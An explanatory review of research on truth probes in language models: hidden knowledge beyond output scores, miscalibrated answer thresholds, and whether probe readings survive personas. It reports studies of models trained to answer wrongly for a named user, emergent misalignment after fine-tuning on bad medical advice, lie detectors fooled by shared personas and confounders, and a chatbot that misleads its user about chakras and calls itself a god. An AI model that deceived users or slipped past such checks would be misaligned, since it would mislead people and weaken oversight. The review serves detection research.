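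The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the known correct answer if it was missing, and had another model grade them all. They then compared a linear probe with three external scores: the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and its probability of judging the answer correct.

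The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external score, as 0.70 is to 0.50. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge a candidate answer, so asking a different question can recover part of the knowledge that seems to be missing from a model's answers.

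In 7.2 percent of cases, the probe ranked the known correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the known one a probability below 0.01. Selecting the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, because this method can't select an answer that the model never writes.

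This is strong evidence that the probe extracted something that the three external scores missed. It is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, which by definition requires an internal score to beat every external one. The probability of an answer under an expert prompt is also an external score, and the researchers did not test it. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds as the test questions, while the external scores used no labelled questions. The researchers also did not compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the text. They removed overlapping facts from the training questions, so the probe can't have memorised the answers, but it may have learned what a likely record label or spouse looks like.

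### A model that always answers Yes

Villuri and colleagues tested whether closing such a gap requires looking inside the network. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and required it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as an added "not" or two swapped names.

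The model answered YES 1,200 times, and did so again when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Its accuracy was therefore exactly 50 percent, and its written answers contained no information about which conclusions were valid.

The answer margin had an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe on the activations reached 0.964. The problems used 30 logical structures, each set in 20 subject areas, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training. A classifier that compared the wording of the premises and the conclusion reached only 0.759.

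The model answered YES every time because all its margins were above zero, the point at which it switches from NO to YES. Suppose that two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four and gets half of them right. If the researcher raises the threshold for YES from zero to 3.5, all four answers are right, because the model already gave both valid conclusions higher margins than the invalid ones.

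The threshold offset measures how far the margins lie from the switching point:

offset = average margin / standard deviation of the margins.

In the example, this is 3.5 / 1.12, or about 3.1. For Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6. The researchers fitted one new threshold on 29 of the structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. The fitted threshold was 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if the model gave YES a normalised probability of about 0.95 or more.

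This correction needs almost no labels. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same 81 percent accuracy and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. But a threshold fitted under one phrasing of the question often did worse under another, with accuracy between 63 and 83 percent, so it has to be set again for each phrasing.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. Accuracy rose to about 81 percent and the offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. These figures exclude the two structures that supplied the examples. The examples mostly moved the margins down together, but they also changed the order somewhat, and the rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.79. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90 percent, more than any threshold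 could achieve on the original margins.

The pattern extended beyond one prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three phrasings, four sets of answer words and two option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). The ranking of the conclusions varied much less than accuracy did.

The probe's advantage shrank in larger models:

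| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's written answers got worse for an unrelated reason. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as errors. Anyone who compared a probe only with the written answers would have found a gap of about ten points and might have attributed it to hidden knowledge.

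The probe's advantage over the margin of the 8-billion-parameter model was only 0.008, but the margin could have gained at most 0.020, so the probe removed about 40 percent of the margin's remaining ranking errors. For the smallest model, it removed about two thirds. The internal reading was therefore still better, but the task had become too easy to show by how much.

The 4-billion-parameter model gave 82 wrong answers, and the probe was right on about 52 of them. The two overall accuracies imply that the model was right and the probe wrong on about 30 other questions. A method that always chose the correct one when they differed would have scored 97.5 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for the model and 95.0 percent for the probe.

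### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use these measurements in a test for models whose written answers are no better than chance. The test compares the margin's AUROC with the probe's.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealment | about 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
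| Absence | low | low | neither |

Real cases can be mixtures. For Qwen3-0.6B, the diagnosis was mostly miscalibration, with the difference of 0.076 as a small amount of concealment.

The third diagnosis came from a second task, in which the model has to say whether an ant that starts at the centre of a grid ends at a given position after several moves. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone didn't show whether it was right. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. This is evidence that the probe doesn't produce a high score whenever the written answers fail. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin only 0.587. Concealment was therefore larger on these shorter paths than on the logic problems. The paper's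 emphasis on thresholds tends to obscure this difference.

An answer counts as absent if no linear probe found it, though another kind of classifier might. Part of the signal on the logic problems came from the conclusions themselves. Without the premises in the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, because sentences with an added "not" often sound implausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, a probe without the premises fell to 0.592, while one with the premises reached 0.915. So the network used the premises, but the headline figure overstates how much.

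The tasks were also synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The prompt contained everything needed for the answer, whereas a question about knuckles or aspartame depends on what the model has learned.

This difference may explain why Villuri and colleagues conclude that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, while Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap after checking those scores. A threshold cannot account for the 40 percent, because K depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. A model may leave more of the relevant information out of its output when it recalls an obscure fact than when it checks a short argument. Unequal use of labels could also explain some of the gap.

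The results of Liu and colleagues are easier to reinterpret. Their models scored 51.1 and 50.4 percent on CREAK, the dataset with most of the "deception". A strong preference for answering "true" or "false" would produce such scores. A badly placed threshold would make a model confidently wrong on half the claims, including many that a probe could classify. Computing the AUROC of the old models' margins would test this conjecture.

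Laubrock reports a case that the three diagnoses don't cover. After post-training, Qwen3-8B's margins on the newspaper texts had a sensitivity equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.24, well below chance. The model tended to prefer the answer "AI" more strongly for texts by people than for texts by AI. No threshold can produce this, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the texts. Villuri and colleagues saw an even clearer reversal when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it separated the two classes nearly perfectly but favored the wrong letter.

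Worked examples were also less effective in Laubrock's study. Giving the models 16 examples reliably improved sensitivity in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages, but two of the post-trained models stayed below chance. Authorship is an unusual judgment, so Laubrock also tested whether the models could judge the truth of negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes classified these almost perfectly in every model. Several base models' answers did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected this. A gap between the probe and the answers in a base model may therefore not exist in the assistant made from it.

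### What an expert prompt may be changing

If four worked examples can add 31 points of accuracy mostly by moving a threshold, an expert prompt might work the same way. A simulated expert may be less willing to say yes, which would raise accuracy on a set of questions full of popular myths even if the expert were no better than anyone else at telling a myth from a fact. None of the threshold studies described here tested this inference.

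Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgments, separates the two effects. Let H be the share of true claims to which a model says yes, and FA the share of false claims to which it says yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates true from false. The criterion c measures how reluctant it is to say yes.

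A model with H = 0.84 and FA = 0.16 has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If it says yes more readily, so that H = 0.977 and FA = 0.5, then d′ is still 2 but c is −1. With equal numbers of true and false claims, its accuracy falls from 84 to 74 percent. A prompt that moved c back to 0 would raise accuracy by ten points without improving the model's ability to separate true claims from false ones. (A model that always says yes has H = FA = 1, for which z is infinite, so the researcher has to calculate sensitivity from its margins instead.)

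The mixture account from earlier also predicts that moving weight from folklore writers to physicians will lower the margin for "knuckle cracking causes arthritis" but not for a true medical claim. That would change how the claims rank by margin and raise the AUROC. If an expert prompt only moved a threshold, it would lower both margins by about the same amount.

The best existing evidence concerns warnings rather than expert prompts. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent five models false notices, such as bogus payment requests, along with matching genuine ones, and recorded which requests the models carried out with simulated tools. A short warning about misinformation cut the share of false requests that Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out from 29 to 7 percent, and the share of genuine ones from 89 to 48 percent. If we treat carrying out a request as a yes, d′ fell from about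 1.8 to 1.4 and c rose from −0.3 to 0.8, so the model became more reluctant to act on any request without becoming more selective. Yet when the models rated how credible each notice was, the same warning helped them separate false notices from genuine ones. A prompt can therefore change both a model's general reluctance and its ability to tell false from genuine, and the balance may depend on whether the model is judging or acting.

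Some of the earlier findings on expert prompts look like changes of threshold. When prompted to answer as Professor Smith, GPT-3 declined far more questions but gave few additional answers that were both true and informative. The prompt also contains several answered questions, which could recentre the margins in the way Villuri and colleagues observed, regardless of the persona. If a preference for one letter caused Llama's collapse on multiple-choice questions, that would be the four-option equivalent of a threshold change.

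To test the idea, a researcher could record the margins for the same claims under a plain prompt and an expert prompt, then fit a threshold to each on separate questions. Suppose accuracy is 60 percent with the plain prompt and 75 percent with the expert prompt. If fitting a threshold raises the plain prompt to 75 percent and doesn't improve the expert prompt, then describing an expert helped no more than fitting a threshold did. If the expert prompt is still more accurate with both thresholds fitted, and its AUROC is higher, then it brought out information that the plain answer didn't use, and the probe has to beat the expert prompt's score.

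## Testing whether the internal reading changes with the persona

Suppose a researcher shows a model the statement "The Sun travels around the Earth" twice, first under its ordinary assistant prompt and then under a prompt to play a medieval astronomer. The model's written verdict will probably change. The probe's score should stay low if it reads one record of truth that the network uses for every speaker, but should rise if it reads what the current speaker would assert.

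A single statement's score can mislead, because a new prompt may raise or lower all scores together. The researcher therefore needs to compare the scores of several true and false statements that the character gets wrong, all under the same prompt. An AUROC near 1 means that the scores still track the facts, one near 0 means that they track the character's beliefs, and one near 0.5 means that they track neither. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.8 under the assistant prompt, and two false ones score 0.3 and 0.2. If the astronomer prompt changes these scores to 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, every score has fallen but the AUROC is still 1. If it changes them to 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the AUROC is 0.

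Four groups of researchers have run versions of this test since 2023, and their results conflict.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. In the geography questions, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

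The researchers fitted probes to activations from Alice's prompts and then used them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so fitting a probe there can't show which one it has learned to detect. The two answers differ in Bob's prompts, so using the probe there can show which one it detects.

In the middle layers, the probes usually continued to report the correct answer while the model gave Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured this as

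recovery = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes only to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was then 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 percent of the gap.

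Missing information seems to explain little of the remaining loss. A probe fitted to correct answers in Bob's own prompts reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The network therefore still encoded the correct answer when writing Bob's answer, but the direction found in Alice's prompts fitted Bob's prompts slightly less well. In later layers, some probes switched to Bob's answers, so the choice of layer matters. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions, a rule that requires no data from Bob.

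These probes also depended on a truthful persona. The researchers fitted them only where training had made the model answer correctly, using Alice's answers as labels. The 89 percent result shows that a direction found with a reliable speaker still works with an unreliable one, but not that researchers could find the direction without a reliable speaker.

Bob is also a very simple character, little more than a name attached to one rule. In most experiments, the researchers taught the models his rule through a small add-on to the network's weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery on the harder test fell from 76 to 69 percent, averaged over all but the largest model. The drop is small, but it suggests the result could depend on how deeply training instils a persona.

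### Historical figures with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues used characters with whole worldviews. Their 15 main personas include Charles Darwin in 1882, Marie Curie and Thucydides, as well as general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 era-believed statements, which are false claims that the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They also collected 120 era-false statements, which are claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a probe that tracks only facts should not separate them.

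The researchers induced each persona in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, supplied up to 32 biographical questions and answers, fine-tuned the model on 300 replies written in character, or used Open Character Training. This last method trains a model on replies that follow a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then on descriptions of itself as that character. The researchers placed each test statement in the user's message and read the activations at its last token. They rescaled the scores so that simple false statements averaged 0 and simple true ones averaged 1.

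After fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but its scores for era-believed statements rose only from about 0.38 to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The era-believed statements started well above the simple false ones, perhaps because old scientific theories sound more plausible than a claim that puts a city in the wrong country.

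Sturgeon and colleagues tested how firmly the models held these claims by presenting each one as the model's own earlier reply and adding, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended 14 percent of the era-believed claims, compared with 65 percent of the true ones and 0.5 percent of the era-false ones. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

Open Character Training had more effect than fine-tuning. The model defended 62 percent of its era-believed claims, and the reported shift in the probe's scores was 0.124. This may not be comparable with the 0.05 for fine-tuning, because the paper later describes the 0.124 as the difference between the shifts of the era-believed and era-false statements. Results at a later layer support the same ranking. With a probe refitted to each trained model, the difference there was 0.201 after character training and close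 to zero after fine-tuning. With the original model's probe, the 0.201 shrank to about 0.04. Character training had rotated the truth direction, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of probe and scale.

### Selective protection of a character's beliefs

A persona prompt can affect the truth scores without making the character's beliefs look true. Sturgeon and colleagues found that persona prompts lowered the scores of true and false statements alike, but lowered those of era-believed statements least. At layer 30, in the probe's raw units, era-false statements fell by 1.88 and era-believed ones by 0.91. The protection gap is the difference between the two shifts:

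gap = −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97.

Darwin's claim about the aether did not move to the true side. It just fell less than other false claims on similar topics.

The researchers fitted the probe to bare sentences. When they put true and false statements into the chat format, the probe did no better than chance at telling them apart at layers 24 to 30, but it reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. The gap at layer 56 was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas, so the effect does not depend on the layers where the probe was unreliable.

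Most of the gap may come from the historical setting or the longer prompt rather than the particular character. In a control at layer 30, a prompt with 32 biographical facts about the right person gave a gap of 0.88. Facts about the other historical personas gave 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts unrelated to any of them gave 0.33. Only about 0.2 would then be due to the person. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the gap does not simply measure what the character would say.

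A small shift in probe scores would mean little if the probe could not register a large one. Emergent misalignment provides a comparison. It is a side effect of some fine-tuning, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the misaligned Llama model, scores for false claims that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible rose by 0.28, while scores for simple factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01. Across all categories, the model defended 56 percent of its false claims and reasoned from 82 percent of them. The amount of training does not explain the difference from role-play, since with 7,049 training examples each, a misaligned model defended 46 percent of its false claims and a model trained to be Ada Lovelace defended 3 percent.

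Defending a claim is weak evidence that the internal reading has changed. The misaligned models defended simple factual falsehoods at high rates, although their probe scores for these statements had hardly moved. Probe scores and defence were more closely linked in the fine-tuned historical personas, but the link was still modest. The defence rate rose from about 7 percent for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27 percent for those one standard deviation above it.

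### Conversations that reverse the reading

Users can also draw a chatbot into a role over many messages. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what this does to a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They completed yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, placed the answers in the assistant's reply, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They fitted the probe to generic questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they calculated

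factuality margin = probe score of the correct answer − probe score of the incorrect answer,

and added these up over a set of questions. (The answer margin, by contrast, comes from the model's output scores.) If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the factuality margin is 5. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, it becomes −3, and the probe now favours the wrong answer.

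In a very short conversation, the user announced that it was opposite day, and the prompt showed the model answering two questions wrongly. The simplest version of the probe then ranked false answers above true ones. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore refitted it with opposite-day prompts among the training examples, labelling each answer by whether it was actually true. The refitted probe was reliable on opposite day, and they used it for the main tests.

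They then replayed two conversations to the model as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The factuality margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions on the subject of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

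| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic facts, consciousness conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Generic facts, chakras conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The probe therefore failed on the same subjects as the written answers did. Someone using it to check this chatbot would have received accurate readings on sound and space, but reversed readings on the subjects where the chatbot was misleading its user.

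Gemma had not written either conversation, but the result was similar when the researchers reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. They also gave Gemma an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the reading switched back and forth with the speaker. A lasting change in what the model knows could not easily explain this switching, so Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to role-play.

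The model also partly recovered after a further exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier replies about chakras. The margin moved back toward the correct answers but remained negative.

Fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious. False ideas in the text evidently do not reverse the probe unless the model is also playing someone who asserts them.

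Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, failed more widely. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90 percent of the generic questions correctly. After a conversation, these runs often did worse than chance even on generic questions, which the supervised probe still classified correctly.

The effect of an intervention can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether the answer should be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, or after the consciousness conversation, shifting the activations along this direction made the model answer "Yes" more often, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same shift made it answer "No" more often. The researchers did not test ITI, but any method that adds one fixed shift in every context could have the same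 problem.

The evidence comes from only a few conversations, and the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed (qualia are subjective conscious experiences). The chakras result is stronger in this respect, because its questions have clearer answers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

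### Fifteen characters who reject the facts

von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They wrote prompts for 15 anti-factual personas, meaning characters who reject established facts. Five exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther. Another five come from fictional worlds, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and the rest from history, such as a medieval physician. For each of 1,486 questions, every model gave one answer as its default assistant and one in character.

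The researchers define truth by the model's default belief, which is what it consistently says as its ordinary assistant persona when nothing rewards a false answer. To identify this belief, they sampled five answers to each question under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and discarded the question if the assistant disagreed with the facts. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even when the character would believe it. They do this because a false claim can harm a user whatever the model's reason for making it.

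This standard limits what the test can show, because the default assistant is itself a persona and the researchers kept only questions it answers correctly. A probe that tracked the facts would therefore get the same score as one that tracked what the assistant would say. For example, if a model's default assistant believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a question about that would not be in the dataset. A good score shows that the reading still matches the default assistant's answers while the model plays someone else. It can't show that the reading would be right where the assistant is wrong, or rule out that the direction represents a truthful speaker.

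### The shared-persona test

In the original dataset, all the true answers follow an assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this shortcut by putting both answers after the same character prompt. For example, "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" comes before both the assistant's statement that the Moon landing was real and the character's claim that the government filmed it on a secret set.

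Some probes that had looked accurate now ranked false answers above true ones. Cooney's detector reads the model's activations at its Yes or No answer to whether it has just lied. On Llama, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. To check whether this was because they had inserted answers that the model would not normally give after that prompt, the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead. The same detector then scored 0.991, so inserted text alone does not explain the fall.

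They proposed three confounders, properties that usually accompany truth and that a probe might have learned instead. For each, they built a test in which the false answer has the property and the true answer lacks it.

- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually more probable as text. In the original dataset, this was so for 83 percent of the pairs. The test shows the model a game that gives points for false answers, until a false answer becomes the more probable continuation every time.
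- **Persona belief.** True answers usually agree with what the speaker thinks. In the test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt says that the reply need not agree with her.
- **Compliance.** True answers usually follow instructions. The test asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right one.

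The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama, described by what their developers trained them on.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
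| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe, which von Klinski and colleagues trained on data designed to separate truth from the confounders. Some examples tell the model to answer "No" to every question, then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is still labelled true, although it breaks the instruction and is very improbable. The probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to avoid those errors. The score of 0.976 is more informative, because the training data contained no flat-earther or medieval-physician personas.

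The confounders explain only part of the failures. The probe trained on paired replies had the worst compliance score in the table but hardly changed in the shared-persona test. On Gemma 4, Cooney's detector scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

The new probe also did worse with some characters than with others. Its AUROC was 0.892 for a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter, compared with 0.998 for a Ptolemaic astronomer. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was only 0.693. The researchers suggest that training text describes fictional worlds like Harry Potter's in such detail that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

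### Why the results conflict

The four designs differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Source of the persona | Claims | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | A name linked to errors by training | Arithmetic, geography and other checkable questions | End of the prompt or the answer |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | A prompt, biographical examples or fine-tuning | Outdated beliefs | End of a statement in the user's message |
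| Lampinen and colleagues | A conversation | Consciousness and chakras | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply |
| von Klinski and colleagues (new probe) | A system prompt | Facts that the default assistant gets right | End of the assistant's reply |

The results conflict most sharply on Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen and colleagues found that the reading reversed, while von Klinski and colleagues' new probe scored 0.900 with a shared persona. Both groups used the same model, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

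Differences in training data are the best-tested explanation for why some probes fail and others don't. On Llama, including instructions to answer wrongly in the training examples raised the shared-persona AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975, with the same factual topics in both versions. On Gemma 4, the probe without such examples scored 0.215 and the full new probe scored 0.988. But the opposite-day examples that Lampinen and colleagues used serve the same purpose, because they also contain true answers that break an instruction. Their probe still reversed, and the conversations had similar effects with and without those examples. Training a probe to separate truth from obedience therefore helps with short character prompts but doesn't guarantee a stable reading in a conversation.

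The other three groups mostly used short prompts, which von Klinski and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. The length of the conversation alone seems an unlikely cause, however. Stories barely changed the reading, and in the argument between two models the reading changed from one message to the next. The 32 biographical exchanges that Sturgeon and colleagues used also did not change the reading of false beliefs from false to true, although only about half of the model's replies then identified it as the intended person. A conversation may matter more because it shows the model repeatedly defending the claims. No group has tested this by giving a model the same character and questions through both a system prompt and a long conversation.

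Within a single conversation, the internal reading held for generic facts and reversed for topical questions, so the kind of question matters. But the topical questions were relevant to the role, and the model was also less sure of them. With no preceding conversation, it answered only 78 percent of the chakras questions correctly. The questions that von Klinski and colleagues used were equally relevant to their characters, but the default assistant already answered them correctly and consistently. Relevance to the role is therefore not enough to reverse every probe. A role can plausibly change the reading more easily when the model holds the fact weakly, but nobody has separated the effect of weak knowledge from that of relevance. A researcher could do so by repeating the conversation with only chakras questions that the model always answers correctly by default.

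In the main tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, the claim appears in the user's message. A model playing Darwin can read a user's statement about the aether without treating it as Darwin's own, so the internal reading might look more stable than it would for the model's own words. von Klinski and colleagues object that the design leaves it unclear whether the model would make these statements itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the assistant's turn made no significant difference, but they give no figures. The placement of the claim can't explain the conflict over Gemma 3, because both groups in that conflict read the assistant's turn.

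The choice of which token to read could contribute to that conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues moved an older truth probe from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the assistant's turn, and this alone raised its shared-persona AUROC on Llama from 0.607 to 0.898. Lampinen and colleagues read the word "Yes" or "No", where the activations may depend more on whether that word suits the speaker. They checked many layers but did not move their main reading to the end of the turn. Applying the new probe to their conversations would test this explanation directly, but no group has reported doing so.

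The results for contrast-consistent search also conflict. Mallen and colleagues found that it rarely switched to Bob's answers, while Lampinen and colleagues found that conversations often made it perform worse than chance. Alice's and Bob's prompts were nearly identical apart from the name, while a conversation changes much more of the input. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts on one model, the method's recovery on the harder test fell from 67 percent to about zero. The method may therefore be robust to a change of speaker but not to a change of format.

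None of the four groups tried a prompt that describes a truthful expert. They changed the speaker mainly to characters less reliable than the default assistant, so their results don't show how an expert prompt would affect the internal reading. Farquhar and colleagues found that the Professor Smith prompt made unsupervised methods more accurate on Chinchilla. If a supervised probe also became more accurate under such a prompt, the internal reading would depend partly on the speaker, even if flat-earther personas didn't change it.

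## Testing whether either reading behaves like a degree of belief

Suppose a probe gives 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one. With a cut-off at 0.5, it answers every yes-or-no question correctly, and its AUROC is 1. But a person with these credences would be almost as unsure of every settled fact as of a coin toss. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is therefore not enough to show that a probe's outputs are credences.

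An economist can measure a person's credence by paying for honest reports. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe the usual scheme in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Someone who reports a credence of x in a claim gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, and expects to earn most by reporting their real credence. A model can't receive the money, which may not be an incentive for it anyway, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging a representation by how it behaves.

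### Six conditions and a test for each

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that the numbers are close to the truth on questions the model should be able to answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well. Coherence means that the numbers obey the rules of probability, cover logical combinations of sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Uniformity means that the same method of reading the numbers works across subjects. Use means that the model's output depends on the representation.

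A credence should also be calibrated and respond properly to evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein mention calibration in a footnote, where they suggest testing a model on claims whose truth it can't know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars. They leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time.

They wrote the conditions for representations inside a network, but researchers can run similar tests on an expert answer:

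| Condition | Test for both readings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Take settled facts and average the squared distance of each probability from 1 (if true) or 0 (if false). |
| Coherence | Read a claim, its negation, its paraphrases and its conjunctions separately, then compare the numbers. |
| Uniformity | Fix the probe, or the expert prompt and its threshold, on one subject and apply it unchanged to others. |
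| Use | Check whether the model's later choices follow the number, and whether they change when the researcher changes it. |
| Calibration | Group claims by probability and count how many in each group are true. |
| Response to evidence | Add relevant and irrelevant premises and compare each change with the one that Bayes' rule requires. |

The probe in the opening example fails even the accuracy test. Its average squared distance is 0.49², or about 0.24, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 it would score by giving 0.5 to every statement.

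### Coherence

The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a reading gives 0.7 to "the drug works" and 0.6 to "the drug does not work". Someone who treated these as fair prices for bets that each pay $1 if the statement is true would pay $1.30 for both. Only one bet can pay out, so they would lose 30 cents whether or not the drug works.

Some readings satisfy this rule by construction. CCS, for example, averages two estimates, so its probabilities for Yes and No are

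½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] and ½[p⁻ + (1 − p⁺)],

which add up to 1 whatever the probe outputs. A CCS probe that passes this test therefore provides no independent evidence that it has found a belief. The normalised probabilities of Yes and No as replies to one question also add up to 1 automatically, so the researcher has to ask about the claim and its negation separately.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Take ten claims, five of them true. Suppose a method gives 0.5 to every claim, 0 to the negations of the true claims and 1 to the negations of the false ones. It is perfectly calibrated on the claims and on the negations, but the numbers it gives a claim and its negation add up to 0.5 for every true claim and 1.5 for every false one, instead of 1.

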